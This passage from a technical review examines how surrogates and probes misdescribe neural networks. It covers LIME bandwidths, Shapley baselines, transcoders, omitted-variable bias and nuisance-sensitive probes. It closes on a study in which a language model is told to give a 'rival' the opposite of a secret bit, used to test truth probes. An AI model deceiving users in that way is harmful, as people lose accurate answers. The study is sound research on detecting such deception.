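The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose an attribute has mean 0 and variance 1, and its value in the original input is 0.5. With four bins, that value falls in the bin from 0 to 0.67. At a bandwidth of about 0.69, the weighted copies are centred on 0.34, the middle of the bin. The attribute's weighted average is then the same inside the bin as outside it, so LIME gives the attribute a coefficient of zero however steeply the output depends on it.

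A very small bandwidth causes a different failure. Almost all the weight falls on copies in the same bins as the original. Their lists contain only ones, so the regression fits a constant. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, saw this when they used LIME to explain a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) trained on wine data. They had turned the bins off, but at a bandwidth of 0.1 the weight was concentrated on the original input, so every coefficient was zero. Raising the bandwidth from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the attributes.

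People use LIME on the assumption that a complicated network is simpler near a given input. That is true of a smooth network, but shrinking LIME's bandwidth only gives more of the altered copies negligible weight, without bringing any of them closer to the input. Gaudel and colleagues fix this by drawing the copies from a continuous distribution that narrows with the bandwidth, and weighting them all equally. As the distribution narrows, the coefficients approach the gradient, the list of the network's slopes at the original input.

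With the best bandwidth for each method, their version recovered all the important attributes of a logistic regression trained on criminal-justice records, while LIME recovered 52 percent. The method doesn't suit decision trees, because a tree's output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few thresholds, so its gradient is nearly always zero. It also can't handle text, because a word can't be partly deleted.

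No single bandwidth works for every input, either. For a deep network that classified the changing brightness of stars, the best values for three inputs ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02. Gaudel and colleagues recommend the bandwidth with the highest local R², which in their tests also tended to recover the important attributes best. This is a reasonable way to choose a neighbourhood, but the surrogate still describes the network only within that neighbourhood. For example, a perfect local surrogate for the x² network has a slope of zero at x = 0, even though the network's output depends on x.

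Anyone using LIME should at least repeat it at several bandwidths. This resembles the reweighting check, except that a change in the coefficients doesn't by itself prove that the network is nonlinear. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula shows that LIME's coefficients can change with the bandwidth even for a linear network, because of the bins. A change does show that the coefficients depend on a setting that has nothing to do with the network. A second check is to compare the surrogate's prediction at the original input with the network's output. Garreau and von Luxburg found that the two generally differ, even for linear networks.

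### Filling in missing attributes

Shapley values don't require a bandwidth, but they do require a different choice of inputs. They come from game theory, and the explanation tool SHAP approximates them. To calculate one, a researcher fixes some of the attributes at their values in the original input, measures how much the average output changes when one more attribute is fixed, and averages that change over every order in which the attributes could be fixed. The researcher must still choose values for the attributes not yet fixed, because the network cannot run on an incomplete input.

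The Shapley value depends on those filler values. For the x² network at x = 1, it is 1² − 0² = 1 if the baseline value for a missing x is 0, and 1² − (−1)² = 0 if the baseline is −1. If the researcher averages over baselines spread evenly from −1 to 1, it is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Gaudel and colleagues note that the right baseline depends on the use. For photographs, it might be a single-colour image.

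Correlated attributes make the choice harder. Suppose A and B both equal 1 in the original input to the network that outputs A and ignores B. If the researcher fills in a missing A without regard to B, A gets a Shapley value of 1 and B gets 0. If the researcher instead draws A from the values that usually occur with B = 1, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4. The second method keeps the inputs realistic but gives credit to B, which the network does not use.

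*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions for an input add up to the model's output minus its average output. It is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

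Suppose someone sees only these attributions and must decide between two hypotheses about the model near the input, such as whether or not raising an attribute slightly would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the worst-case chances of being right under each hypothesis add up to at most 1, which is no better than random guessing.

Three networks with a single attribute, x, illustrate the difficulty. Suppose x is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the networks output x, −x and always 0. At x = 0, each network's output and average output are both 0. Completeness therefore requires an attribution of 0 in all three cases, although a small increase in x raises the first output, lowers the second and does not change the third.

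This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions are useless for the networks people train. It also doesn't apply to LIME, whose coefficients need not add up to the required difference. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, to find out whether a small increase in x would raise the output, a researcher can increase x slightly and run the model again.

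### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

The surrogates discussed so far describe a network from the outside. Researchers also replace part of a network's internal computation with something simpler and study the result. The simplified version may produce the right outputs by a different method than the original network, and then fail when the inputs change.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on small Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. At each position in a text, a Transformer's attention layers select which earlier parts to draw information from by comparing a list of numbers called a query with other lists called keys. Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys, for example by keeping only their main directions of variation, and ran the network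 with the simplified versions.

One task was to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. On new strings with familiar arrangements of brackets, a simplified version of the network that kept just four dimensions made the same prediction as the original nearly 100 percent of the time. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original still made almost no mistakes, but the simplified version often made different predictions. Anyone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

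A surrogate can also do better than the original network on new inputs. Friedman and colleagues tried another simplification, which directs all of the network's attention to the highest-scoring position. It matched the original well on unfamiliar arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so testing a surrogate on one kind of new input is not enough.

Friedman and colleagues then trained networks to complete Java code. Simplified versions of the networks were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but not clearly less faithful on more deeply nested Java. The largest gaps came from copying names from earlier in the code. When they simplified one attention component that seemed to do this copying, its match with the original on repeated words was 75 percent in Java and as low as 61 percent in other languages.

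Friedman and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gaps. The data used for the simplification may lack variation that matters on other inputs, in which case more varied data would help. Alternatively, the simplification may discard a feature that the network needs for unusual inputs, because that feature accounts for so little of the variation in the activations. More data would not necessarily fix that. They studied networks with only two to four layers and simplified one component at a time, so the gaps may differ in size in large language models.

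### Transcoders and memorised answers

A transcoder is a surrogate for a Transformer layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part that processes each position separately. It predicts the MLP's output from its input using a large set of features, units that researchers hope to interpret individually. During training, a sparsity penalty keeps most features inactive on any given input. Researchers then trace how one feature influences another, which is much easier than tracing the original neurons.

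Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, tests whether a transcoder finds the right computation when the answer is known. The network takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, using the formula

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. On random inputs, the transcoder learned these features almost exactly.

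Olah then made one input account for about 5 percent of the training data. This input had 1 in each of its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a feature that activated on this input and produced the whole answer. The network has no such feature and processes the three numbers separately. The sparsity penalty favoured memorisation because it is smaller for one active feature than for three. In Olah's experiments, the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty determined whether such features appeared.

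The memorised feature gives the right output for the repeated input, so comparing outputs won't reveal it until the input is changed slightly. Suppose the feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result in the first three places. For the repeated input, it gives 1, 1, 1, which is correct. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the correct answer is 1.1, 1, 1, but the feature gives 1.1, 1.1, 1.1.

Olah's check compares the Jacobians of the network and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the repeated input, the network's table has nonzero entries only on the diagonal, because each output depends only on its own input. The transcoder's table also has nonzero entries off the diagonal.

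Olah then penalised the transcoder for differences between the two tables. Comparing the full tables would take a lot of computation, so the penalty compares the effects of small changes in random directions. The penalty removed the memorised feature, although some other features remained slightly distorted. The note presents the method as a preliminary idea. A transcoder could learn to manipulate its Jacobian without learning the right mechanism, and in a real network, where many features share the same neurons, a perfect match may not be desirable.

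### Circuits with a missing step

An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce each layer's output from that layer's input. Olah points out that this limits how much its computation can differ from the original network's. For example, two different sorting algorithms can give identical answers for every list, but if their memory also matched after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm.

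A cross-layer transcoder loosens this restriction. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this design in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) because language models often strengthen the same information over several layers, which fills a diagram with near-duplicate features. In their comparison, the average path from the input to the output was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

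Some of the steps that cross-layer transcoders leave out may occur in the original network. For a prompt about the capital Copenhagen, the single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other. The cross-layer version did not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction also happens in the original network, the cross-layer account is unfaithful.

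The 2026 paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a network whose computation is known. The network takes four values, a, b, c and d, and determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer compares the values within each pair, and its second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. The transcoder's first-layer features acted as a lookup table from the four inputs to the final answer, replacing the network's two-step computation with a sum of one-step computations.

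The sparsity penalty encourages this. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty on an active feature depends on the combined length of everything it writes. If the feature writes equally to each layer, that length grows with the square root of the number of layers, so writing to four layers only doubles it compared with writing to one. Once a first-layer feature is active, letting it write the final answer as well adds less to the penalty than activating another feature later.

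Testing more inputs of the intended kind would not expose this mismatch, because there are only 16 combinations of the four values and the transcoder is right on all of them. Cutting the connection between the original network's two layers does expose it. The network then can't produce the answer, whereas the transcoder's account implies that the second layer doesn't depend on the first. Training a separate transcoder for each layer also points to the mismatch, because that version does use a second-layer feature.

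The evidence from real language models is weaker, since nobody knows the correct circuit. The researchers looked at how Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, predicts the word "sell" in a standard software licence. With the cross-layer transcoder, the model appeared to have simply memorised the text. With the single-layer transcoders, general features for present-tense verbs also appeared to be at work. Suppressing those features in the model made it predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. This suggests the model uses the general features, but it doesn't prove the rest of the single-layer account is correct.

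### Testing the circuit in the original network

Ameisen and colleagues use their surrogate to generate hypotheses, which they test by changing activations in the original network, rather than treating their circuits as finished explanations. Used this way, a surrogate that is often wrong can still be useful if it suggests mechanisms nobody would have thought of and the tests can eliminate the wrong ones.

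The tests are necessary because the surrogate matches the network only loosely. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next word matched the original model's for about half the prompts. To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the surrogate's activations and outputs match the model's exactly. They note that the two may still use different mechanisms.

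In one test, Ameisen and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The circuit had one path for the final digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. If this is right, disrupting the features for the final digit of 36 should change the last digit of the answer and leave its size roughly intact. When they reversed the sign of these features in the model, it answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed 9, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. The pattern was not perfect, since suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

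They also compared the influence between pairs of features shown in the circuit with how much removing the first feature changed the second, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made the same change in the surrogate and the model and compared the results one layer later. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes have the same direction, was about 0.8, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a claim about one feature's immediate effect on another is safer than a claim about a long chain of effects.

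These experiments keep the attention patterns fixed, so they leave out any effect a feature has by changing those patterns. They can also confirm a circuit that is missing a step. In the four-value network, changing the original network's first-layer activations changes the final answer, as the lookup table predicts, because the influence passes through the step that the transcoder left out. To find that step, the researcher has to change the first layer while holding its contribution to the second layer's input fixed. The lookup table predicts that the answer will still change, but in the original network it stays the same.

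## Separating a concept from attributes correlated with it

Researchers who work with real texts, photographs or records usually cannot assign the attributes at random. Restaurant reviews that praise the food tend to praise the service too, and most surgeons in a collection of biographies are men. When two attributes are correlated, a surrogate or a probe can lead researchers to mistake the network's use of one for use of the other. Econometricians have a formula for the size of this error in a regression and standard ways to reduce it, but some of these methods are less reassuring when applied to a network than to a survey.

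### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a network's output Y depends on an attribute B, and the output may also depend on A. All three have mean zero. If the researcher has recorded both attributes, the full regression is

Y = τB + γA + e

where τ and γ are the coefficients and e is the remaining error, which least squares makes uncorrelated with both attributes. If the researcher has recorded only B, substituting the full regression for Y in the formula for the slope gives

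short slope = covariance(τB + γA + e, B) / variance(B) = τ + γδ

where δ is the slope from regressing A on B. The omitted-variable bias is γδ, the effect of the omitted variable times its slope on the included one. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call the two factors the omitted variable's impact and its imbalance. Statisticians know the result as Cochran's formula, according to *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022).

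In the earlier example, the output equals A and the correlation between A and B is 0.8. This means τ is 0, γ is 1 and δ is 0.8, so the short slope is 0.8. For the lender's network, a high income adds 20 points and is 60 percentage points more common in North, so the regression attributed 20 × 0.6 = 12 points to the postcode.

The bias can also hide an attribute that the network uses. If a network outputs B − 1.25A, and A and B again have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, regressing the output on B alone gives a slope of 1 − 1.25 × 0.8 = 0, so someone who had recorded only B would conclude that the network ignores it.

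### Controlling by residualising

Adding A to the regression removes the bias. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem describes what the regression then does, in three steps:

1. Regress B on the control A and keep the residual, the part of B that A does not predict.
2. Regress Y on A and keep that residual too.
3. Regress the second residual on the first.

The slope in the last step equals the coefficient on B in the full regression. When the output Y is A itself, nothing remains of Y after step 2, so the slope is zero.

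People sometimes regress a correlated attribute A out of the network's output but forget to regress it out of B, the attribute they are testing. Suppose A and B have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, and the network outputs A + B. Regressing the output on A gives a slope of 1.8, because the slope includes part of B's effect, and leaves a residual of B − 0.8A. Regressing that residual on the original B gives a slope of 0.36, while regressing it on the residual of B gives the correct coefficient of 1.

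Residualising also reduces the information in the sample. After controlling for A, only 36 percent of B's variance remains. If the correlation were 0.99, about 2 percent would remain, and the researcher would need roughly 50 times as many inputs to get the same precision as with an uncorrelated attribute. If A and B agreed on every input, no variance would remain, and no sample would be large enough to separate them.

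Cinelli and Hazlett warn that adding controls indiscriminately can create or amplify bias. Suppose a lender's network looks up the crime rate for each postcode and uses only that rate. Controlling for the crime rate would give the postcode a coefficient of zero, even though changing the postcode on a form would change the score. The researcher should control for attributes that are merely correlated with the postcode, but not for steps through which the postcode affects the score, such as the crime rate.

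### When the control is a noisy label

In practice, the researcher rarely has A itself. For a text, A might be its tone or formality, and the researcher has a label for it from annotators or another model. Suppose this label is M = A + noise, where the noise has variance 1, so half of the label's variance is noise.

The best prediction of A from M is 0.5M, and the best prediction of B is 0.4M. Subtracting these predictions leaves residuals with a covariance of 0.4, and the residual of B has a variance of 0.68, so the coefficient on B is 0.4 / 0.68, or about 0.59. Although the researcher has controlled for A in the usual sense, the regression still gives a large coefficient to an attribute that the network ignores. With 10,000 inputs, the coefficient is about 94 standard errors from zero.

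For a label with noise variance v, the same steps give

coefficient on B = 0.8v / (0.36 + v)

If only a tenth of the label's variance is noise, the coefficient is still 0.19. When noise makes up half of each label's variance, averaging four labels with independent errors lowers the coefficient from 0.59 to 0.33. Averaging would help less if the labels shared errors, as they may when they all come from the same language model.

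People make errors even in simple judgements about text. Klein used reviews that five people had labelled for the opinions expressed about the food and the service. A single annotator agreed with the majority of the other four about 90 percent of the time on whether an edit had changed one of these opinions. So if a coefficient falls when the researcher adds a noisy control, as it does here from 0.80 to 0.59, there is reason to suspect that a better control would lower it further.

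### How strong an omitted variable would have to be

When the researcher has no label for A at all, or doesn't know that A exists, sensitivity analysis asks how strong an omitted variable would have to be to account for the result. Cinelli and Hazlett measure strength with two shares of variance. One, R²_Y, is the share of the output's remaining variance that the omitted variable explains once the regression has taken account of B and any controls. The other, R²_B, is the share of B's remaining variance that it explains, given the controls. The size of the bias is then

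|bias| = √(R²_Y × R²_B / (1 − R²_B)) × (spread of Y left over / spread of B left over)

where the spreads are standard deviations. In the example, A explains all the remaining variance of Y and 64 percent of the variance of B. The square root is 1.33, the spreads are 0.6 and 1, and the bias is 0.80, which is the whole coefficient.

Their *robustness value* condenses this into one number. It is the strength at which an omitted variable with equal values of R²_Y and R²_B would bring the coefficient to zero:

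RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Here f is the coefficient's t-value (the coefficient divided by its standard error) divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of inputs). The formula comes from setting both shares equal to RV in the bias formula and solving RV² / (1 − RV) = f². An ordinary table of regression results is enough to calculate RV. More data doesn't raise RV, because the t-value and the square root grow at the same rate.

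For the regression of Y on B, the t-value is 133 and the square root of the degrees of freedom is 100, so f is 1.33 and the robustness value is about 0.71. An omitted variable that explains less than 71 percent of the remaining variance of the output and less than 71 percent of the variance of B could not remove the effect. In a study of people, that would be a very robust result. Cinelli and Hazlett's main example uses a survey of refugees from Darfur to test whether being injured in an attack changed attitudes to peace. Attitudes have many causes and surveys measure them with error, so a single omitted variable is unlikely to explain 71 percent of the remaining variance.

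### Why this reassures less for networks

A network's output is an exact function of its input. (Text that a language model samples at random is an exception, but the probabilities it samples from are not.) Since there is no measurement error or outside cause, all the variance a surrogate leaves unexplained comes from input features it omits, a relation it fits with the wrong shape, or both. A single omitted feature can account for all of it, as A does here.

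The robustness value of 0.71 therefore does not rule out A in the example. It rules out only variables that are below the threshold on both measures, and A explains 64 percent of B but 100 percent of what remains of the output.

Cinelli and Hazlett also propose an extreme scenario, which suits networks better, in which the omitted variable explains all the remaining variance of the output. To bring the coefficient to zero, that variable would also have to explain as large a share of B's variance as B explains of the output's, given any controls. In the example that share is 0.64, exactly the share of B's variance that A explains, as it should be when the true effect is zero.

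Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett add in *sensemakr*, a tutorial for the software, that the analysis covers several omitted variables acting together, including nonlinear ones, and the wrong functional form for the recorded attributes. These can all be treated as a single variable with their combined explanatory power. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) derives a bound of similar product form on the correlation that imperfect control leaves between two variables, without assuming a linear model. Neither result changes the conclusion for a network, where the combined explanatory power for the output is always 100 percent.

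The researcher therefore has to justify an assumption about how strongly the omitted features are related to B. If those features explain at most a quarter of B's variance, the bias in the example is at most 0.35, and the true coefficient is at least 0.45. If the researcher builds inputs in which B varies independently of everything else, the bias is zero.

When inputs come from the world, people often defend such a limit by comparing the omitted variable with a recorded one. In the Darfur study, the attackers could hardly choose their victims within a village, except that they targeted women for sexual violence. One can therefore argue that no omitted variable predicts who was harmed as well as gender does, and Cinelli and Hazlett turn such claims into formal bounds. A comparable argument about a language model would need a reason to think that the researcher's list already includes the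 attribute most closely tied to B, and researchers usually don't have one.

### Omitted variables inside a network

Networks can have omitted-variable bias of their own, as well as causing it in the surrogates that describe them. The last layer of a network is often a linear fit on the activations below it, much like a probe. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, apply the econometric formula there. Suppose the average outcome is a sum of two parts, f(X) from an image X and g(Z) from a recorded variable Z such as age. They prove that a network trained on images alone converges to

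f(X) + E[g(Z) | X]

The second term is the average effect of Z among cases with that image. For example, men are more likely than women to misuse alcohol, for social reasons, and a brain scan reveals sex. A network trained to predict alcohol misuse from scans can therefore assign a higher probability of misuse to any brain that looks male, even one with no sign of the disorder.

A common remedy is to train the network as usual and then remove the correlation between its predictions and Z. Pfeuffer and colleagues show that this generally leaves the bias in place. Suppose X is a single number, X and Z have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the outcome is X + Z. A fit on X alone gives 1.8X. Removing the part that Z predicts leaves 1.8 × (X − 0.8Z). This is uncorrelated with Z, but the multiplier on the part of X unrelated to Z is still 1.8 when it should be 1. Penalising the correlation during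 training also gives a biased result whenever some of Z's influence on the outcome passes through the image.

The proposed method trains the network first, then refits only its last layer with Z added as a control, using separate data for each stage. Training everything together works poorly on small samples because a flexible network can find a pattern in the images that matches Z on every training case, and the effects of Z and the pattern then can't be estimated separately.

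Pfeuffer and colleagues tested this on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. They resampled the training data so that high alcohol consumption depended on age, then tested on data where it did not. The AUROC of an ordinary network fell from about 0.70 to about 0.62. Controlling for age recovered most of the loss, but only when the two stages used separate data. The method also needs a record of Z, and errors in that record have the same effect as the noisy label of A, leaving the correction incomplete no matter how much data is used.

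### How a nuisance enters a probe

A surrogate goes wrong because its regression leaves out a variable. A probe has access to the whole activation, including any information about the nuisance attribute, but it can still go wrong because of its training labels. If the nuisance attribute agrees with the target on most training examples, it helps predict the labels, so the fitting procedure gives it weight.

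The arithmetic is the same as for the noisy control. Suppose the target is A, and the activation has two entries, one equal to A plus noise of equal variance and the other equal to B. If the correlation between A and B is 0.8, the least-squares probe for A puts a weight of 0.26 on the noisy copy of A and 0.59 on B, so it mostly measures B. These weights are correct for predicting A, since they explain 74 percent of its variance, compared with 50 percent for the noisy copy alone. If A and B were uncorrelated in the training data, the weights would be 0.5 and 0.

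Accuracy on held-out data of the same kind cannot reveal the problem. For binary labels, the earlier argument about the score T + 0.6N applies to any score T + αN with α between 0 and 1. Flipping N changes this score by α times as much as flipping T does, so the score can have a perfect AUROC whether the nuisance effect is 1 percent or 99 percent of the effect of T.

### Equally accurate probes compared

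Klein measured how much real probes differ in this respect. Besides the restaurant reviews, the study used short biographies, where the probe had to distinguish surgeons from nurses and the nuisance was gender. It also used Amazon product reviews in two settings where the probe had to detect negative opinions. The nuisance was negation words such as "not" in one setting and first-person words such as "I" in the other.

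Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes per setting on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes covered seven depths of the network and three fitting methods: the difference between the average activations of the two classes, logistic regression, and partial least squares, which builds a prediction from a few directions that vary together with the label. In the main experiment, the target concept and the nuisance attribute agreed on 90 percent of the training examples.

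Klein then used versions of the texts edited to change only the nuisance. People had written the restaurant edits, and a language model made the others, for instance by swapping a biography's pronouns and first name. Two language models checked each edit, and Klein kept it only if both found the target unchanged. As a baseline, Klein used placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much a score moves when neither attribute changes. The typical placebo shift was 1 to 6 percent of the gap between the target classes.

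The table gives the shift from nuisance edits as a percentage of the same gap. It includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good service | Good food | 54–83 | 25–63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42 | 11–33 |
| Negative review | Negation | 3–12 | 2–11 |
| Negative review | First person | 11–22 | 6–25 |

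On the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were equivalent to the best in accuracy, but some of these were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others. Accuracy therefore gave no basis for choosing among them.

More accurate probes are not reliably less sensitive to the nuisance attribute. Among the reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for Gemma on restaurant reviews to +0.38 for Gemma on biographies. A plausible reason the sign changes is that a probe can improve its AUROC on such data either by reading the target more cleanly or by using the nuisance more. Klein treats the confidence intervals on these correlations as descriptive because many of the probes are close variants of each other.

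Checking that a probe's score responds to the target concept doesn't show whether it also responds to correlated attributes. When an edit changed the opinion of the service, the scores of the most accurate probes shifted by 84 to 119 percent of the gap, as they should. But the same probes' responses to edits about food ranged from slightly negative to 89 percent.

The quality of the edits is the weakest part of this evidence. The two checking models often disagreed about which edits to accept, and two other models marked 12 to 22 percent of a sample of the accepted negation edits as faulty. For the restaurant reviews, accepting different edits changes the size of the shifts but hardly changes the ranking of the probes, which is what matters for the claim about accuracy.

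### The effect of the training data

The two Amazon settings show that a correlation found only in a probe's training set is enough to make the probe sensitive to the correlated attribute. Negation appears in 64 percent of negative reviews and 30 percent of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. When Klein made each nuisance agree with the target on 90 percent of training examples, the typical probe was more sensitive to first-person words, with a shift of 12 to 17 percent against 5 to 6 percent for negation. Probes that simply picked up natural associations should have been more sensitive to negation.

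Training on data where target and nuisance were independent removed most of the effect. For the biographies and both Amazon settings, the average shift among the most accurate probes fell to no more than 8 percent of the gap in either direction. For restaurant reviews with Qwen, it fell to between 2 and 28 percent. Individual restaurant reviews still typically moved by 25 percent, some up and some down.

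Part of what remains arises because the directions for different concepts overlap in activation space. In the restaurant data, the direction that separates good from bad service overlaps with the direction for food, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, where 0 would mean perpendicular. Changing the food opinion therefore also moves the activation along the service direction, even if the training labels are balanced. In a simulation, Klein increased this overlap while keeping the labels independent. The nuisance sensitivity of the ordinary probes rose by more than 80 percent of the gap, while their AUROC changed by at most 0.03.

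### Selecting probes on conflicting examples

When the training data cannot be balanced, a researcher can choose among probes by testing them on examples whose target and nuisance labels conflict, such as reviews that praise the service and complain about the food. This needs nuisance labels but no edits. For the score T + αN, the gap between positives and negatives is 1 + α where the labels agree and only 1 − α where they conflict, so noise in the score causes more errors on the conflicting examples. If these are a tenth of the data, errors on them barely affect the overall AUROC.

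Klein compared choosing the probe with the highest AUROC on conflicting examples with the usual practice of choosing the one with the highest overall AUROC. For Qwen, choosing on conflicting examples reduced the nuisance shift from 69 to 54 percent on restaurant reviews, from 22 to 13 percent on biographies, and from 17 to 11 percent for first-person words. AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average. Little changed for negation, where the probe chosen by overall AUROC was already insensitive to the nuisance attribute.

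Adding probes trained on activations with the nuisance direction removed helped more, lowering the restaurant figure to 34 percent and the biography figure to 3 percent. An ordinary logistic probe trained on balanced restaurant reviews had a shift of 13 percent, so balancing the training data is better when there are enough examples of every combination.

Performance on the conflicting examples is a stress test and should not replace overall accuracy. As Klein points out, a score of −N, which contains only the nuisance, ranks these examples perfectly. The test can also miss a real dependence on the nuisance, because a noiseless score of T + αN passes for any α below 1.

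Testing on examples that break the correlation can reveal severe failures, though. In an additional experiment, Klein trained probes for toxic comments on data where toxicity usually went with a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. On the conflicting examples, the most accurate probes had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank harmless comments that mentioned these groups above toxic comments that did not. Most of the edits were unusable because swapping the group in a sentence often changes what the sentence claims, but the ranking result doesn't depend on them.

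### Grammaticality and probability

A probe can pass this kind of test. Linguists disagree about whether language models distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones or only likely sentences from unlikely ones. Grammaticality and likelihood are correlated but separate. For example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common grammatical mistake, but people are probably more likely to produce it than many grammatical sentences with an odd meaning.

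In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) trained probes for grammaticality on 25 language models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Each probe was the difference between the average activations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. To separate grammaticality from probability, they reversed the usual correlation in the training data, drawing the grammatical examples from the 20 percent of sentences to which the model assigned the lowest probability and the ungrammatical ones from the 20 percent to which it assigned the highest. They then tested the probes on other sets of sentences.

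A probe that tracked only probability should have fallen to chance or below, since it would have learned to label improbable sentences as grammatical. The largest average drop in accuracy for any model was 3.19 percentage points, and some models improved. The smallest models were affected most. However, the probes were only modestly accurate. In the five models with the clearest signal, successful probes averaged about 67 percent accuracy on English sentences, where guessing gives 50 percent.

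Li and Kim also tested whether other properties affected their grammaticality probes. Probes trained on plausible sentences lost an average of 1.06 points on implausible ones, such as sentences whose verb has an impossible kind of subject. Grammaticality probes could also classify sentences by properties such as truth or plausibility in 11 percent of the combinations tested, compared with 56 percent when the second task was another kind of grammatical error. Subtracting the directions for these other properties from a probe hardly changed its performance, while subtracting the average direction of other grammaticality probes reduced it to chance. Li and Kim conclude that their probes measure a mixture of properties, mainly grammaticality.

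Wang, Qiu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), with less control over the training data. They made ungrammatical examples by inserting, deleting or shuffling words in ordinary sentences, which would usually also make the sentences less probable. Across six models and three sets of English test sentences, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the sentence's probability was between 0.09 and 0.47. The probe was better than probability at identifying grammatical sentences and worse at identifying plausible ones, as one would expect if it measured grammar.

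Wang and colleagues also added the sentence's log-probability to the probe as an extra input and found no consistent improvement. This resembles adding a control to a regression, but it is weak evidence about whether the probe uses probability. The activations alone predict the log-probability fairly well (R² between 0.51 and 0.73), so the original probe could already have been using it. Li and Kim's reversed training data is better evidence, because a probe that relied on probability would have failed their test.

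## Labels that always agree in the fitting data

Klein's conflicting examples and Li and Kim's reversed training data both depend on texts in which the target and the nuisance differ, but some datasets contain no such texts. Two labels that agree on every fitting example are aliased, and a researcher cannot determine which of them a fit measures by reanalyzing the data or collecting more of the same kind.

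### Bias and lack of identification

If two correlated attributes A and B sometimes differ, controlling for A can remove the omitted-variable bias in the slope on B, because the cases where they differ help separate their effects. Econometricians call a quantity "identified" if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine its value.

If A and B are equal on every input in the fitting data, the data don't determine the effect of B. Suppose the network outputs A. A surrogate with coefficients of 1 on A and 0 on B matches every output, but so do surrogates with 0 and 1, or 5 and −4. The data determine only the sum of the coefficients. Software that penalises large weights will report about 0.5 for each without warning that the split comes from the penalty. An input where A is 1 and B is 0 would show which of these surrogates is right, because the network outputs 1 and only the first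 surrogate predicts that.

Even when a probe has a unique solution, it can be unclear which property it detects. Suppose every high earner in the lender's data lived in North and everyone else lived elsewhere. An income probe and a postcode probe would then be trained on identical labels and have identical weights. The researcher also couldn't compare postcodes among high earners, because all of them would live in North.

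### The ally and the rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) creates this situation for a probe meant to detect the truth. In a simple game, a prompt gives a language model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag has the value 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are the same, so a researcher who trains a truth probe only on these trials has also trained a probe for the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two labels are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the truth would give the opposite output from one that tracks the prescribed answer.

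The AUROCs of this one probe on rival trials, scored once against each label, must sum to one. Replacing the truth with its opposite swaps the positive and negative example in every pair that AUROC counts, so each correctly ranked pair becomes an incorrectly ranked one:

AUROC for prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

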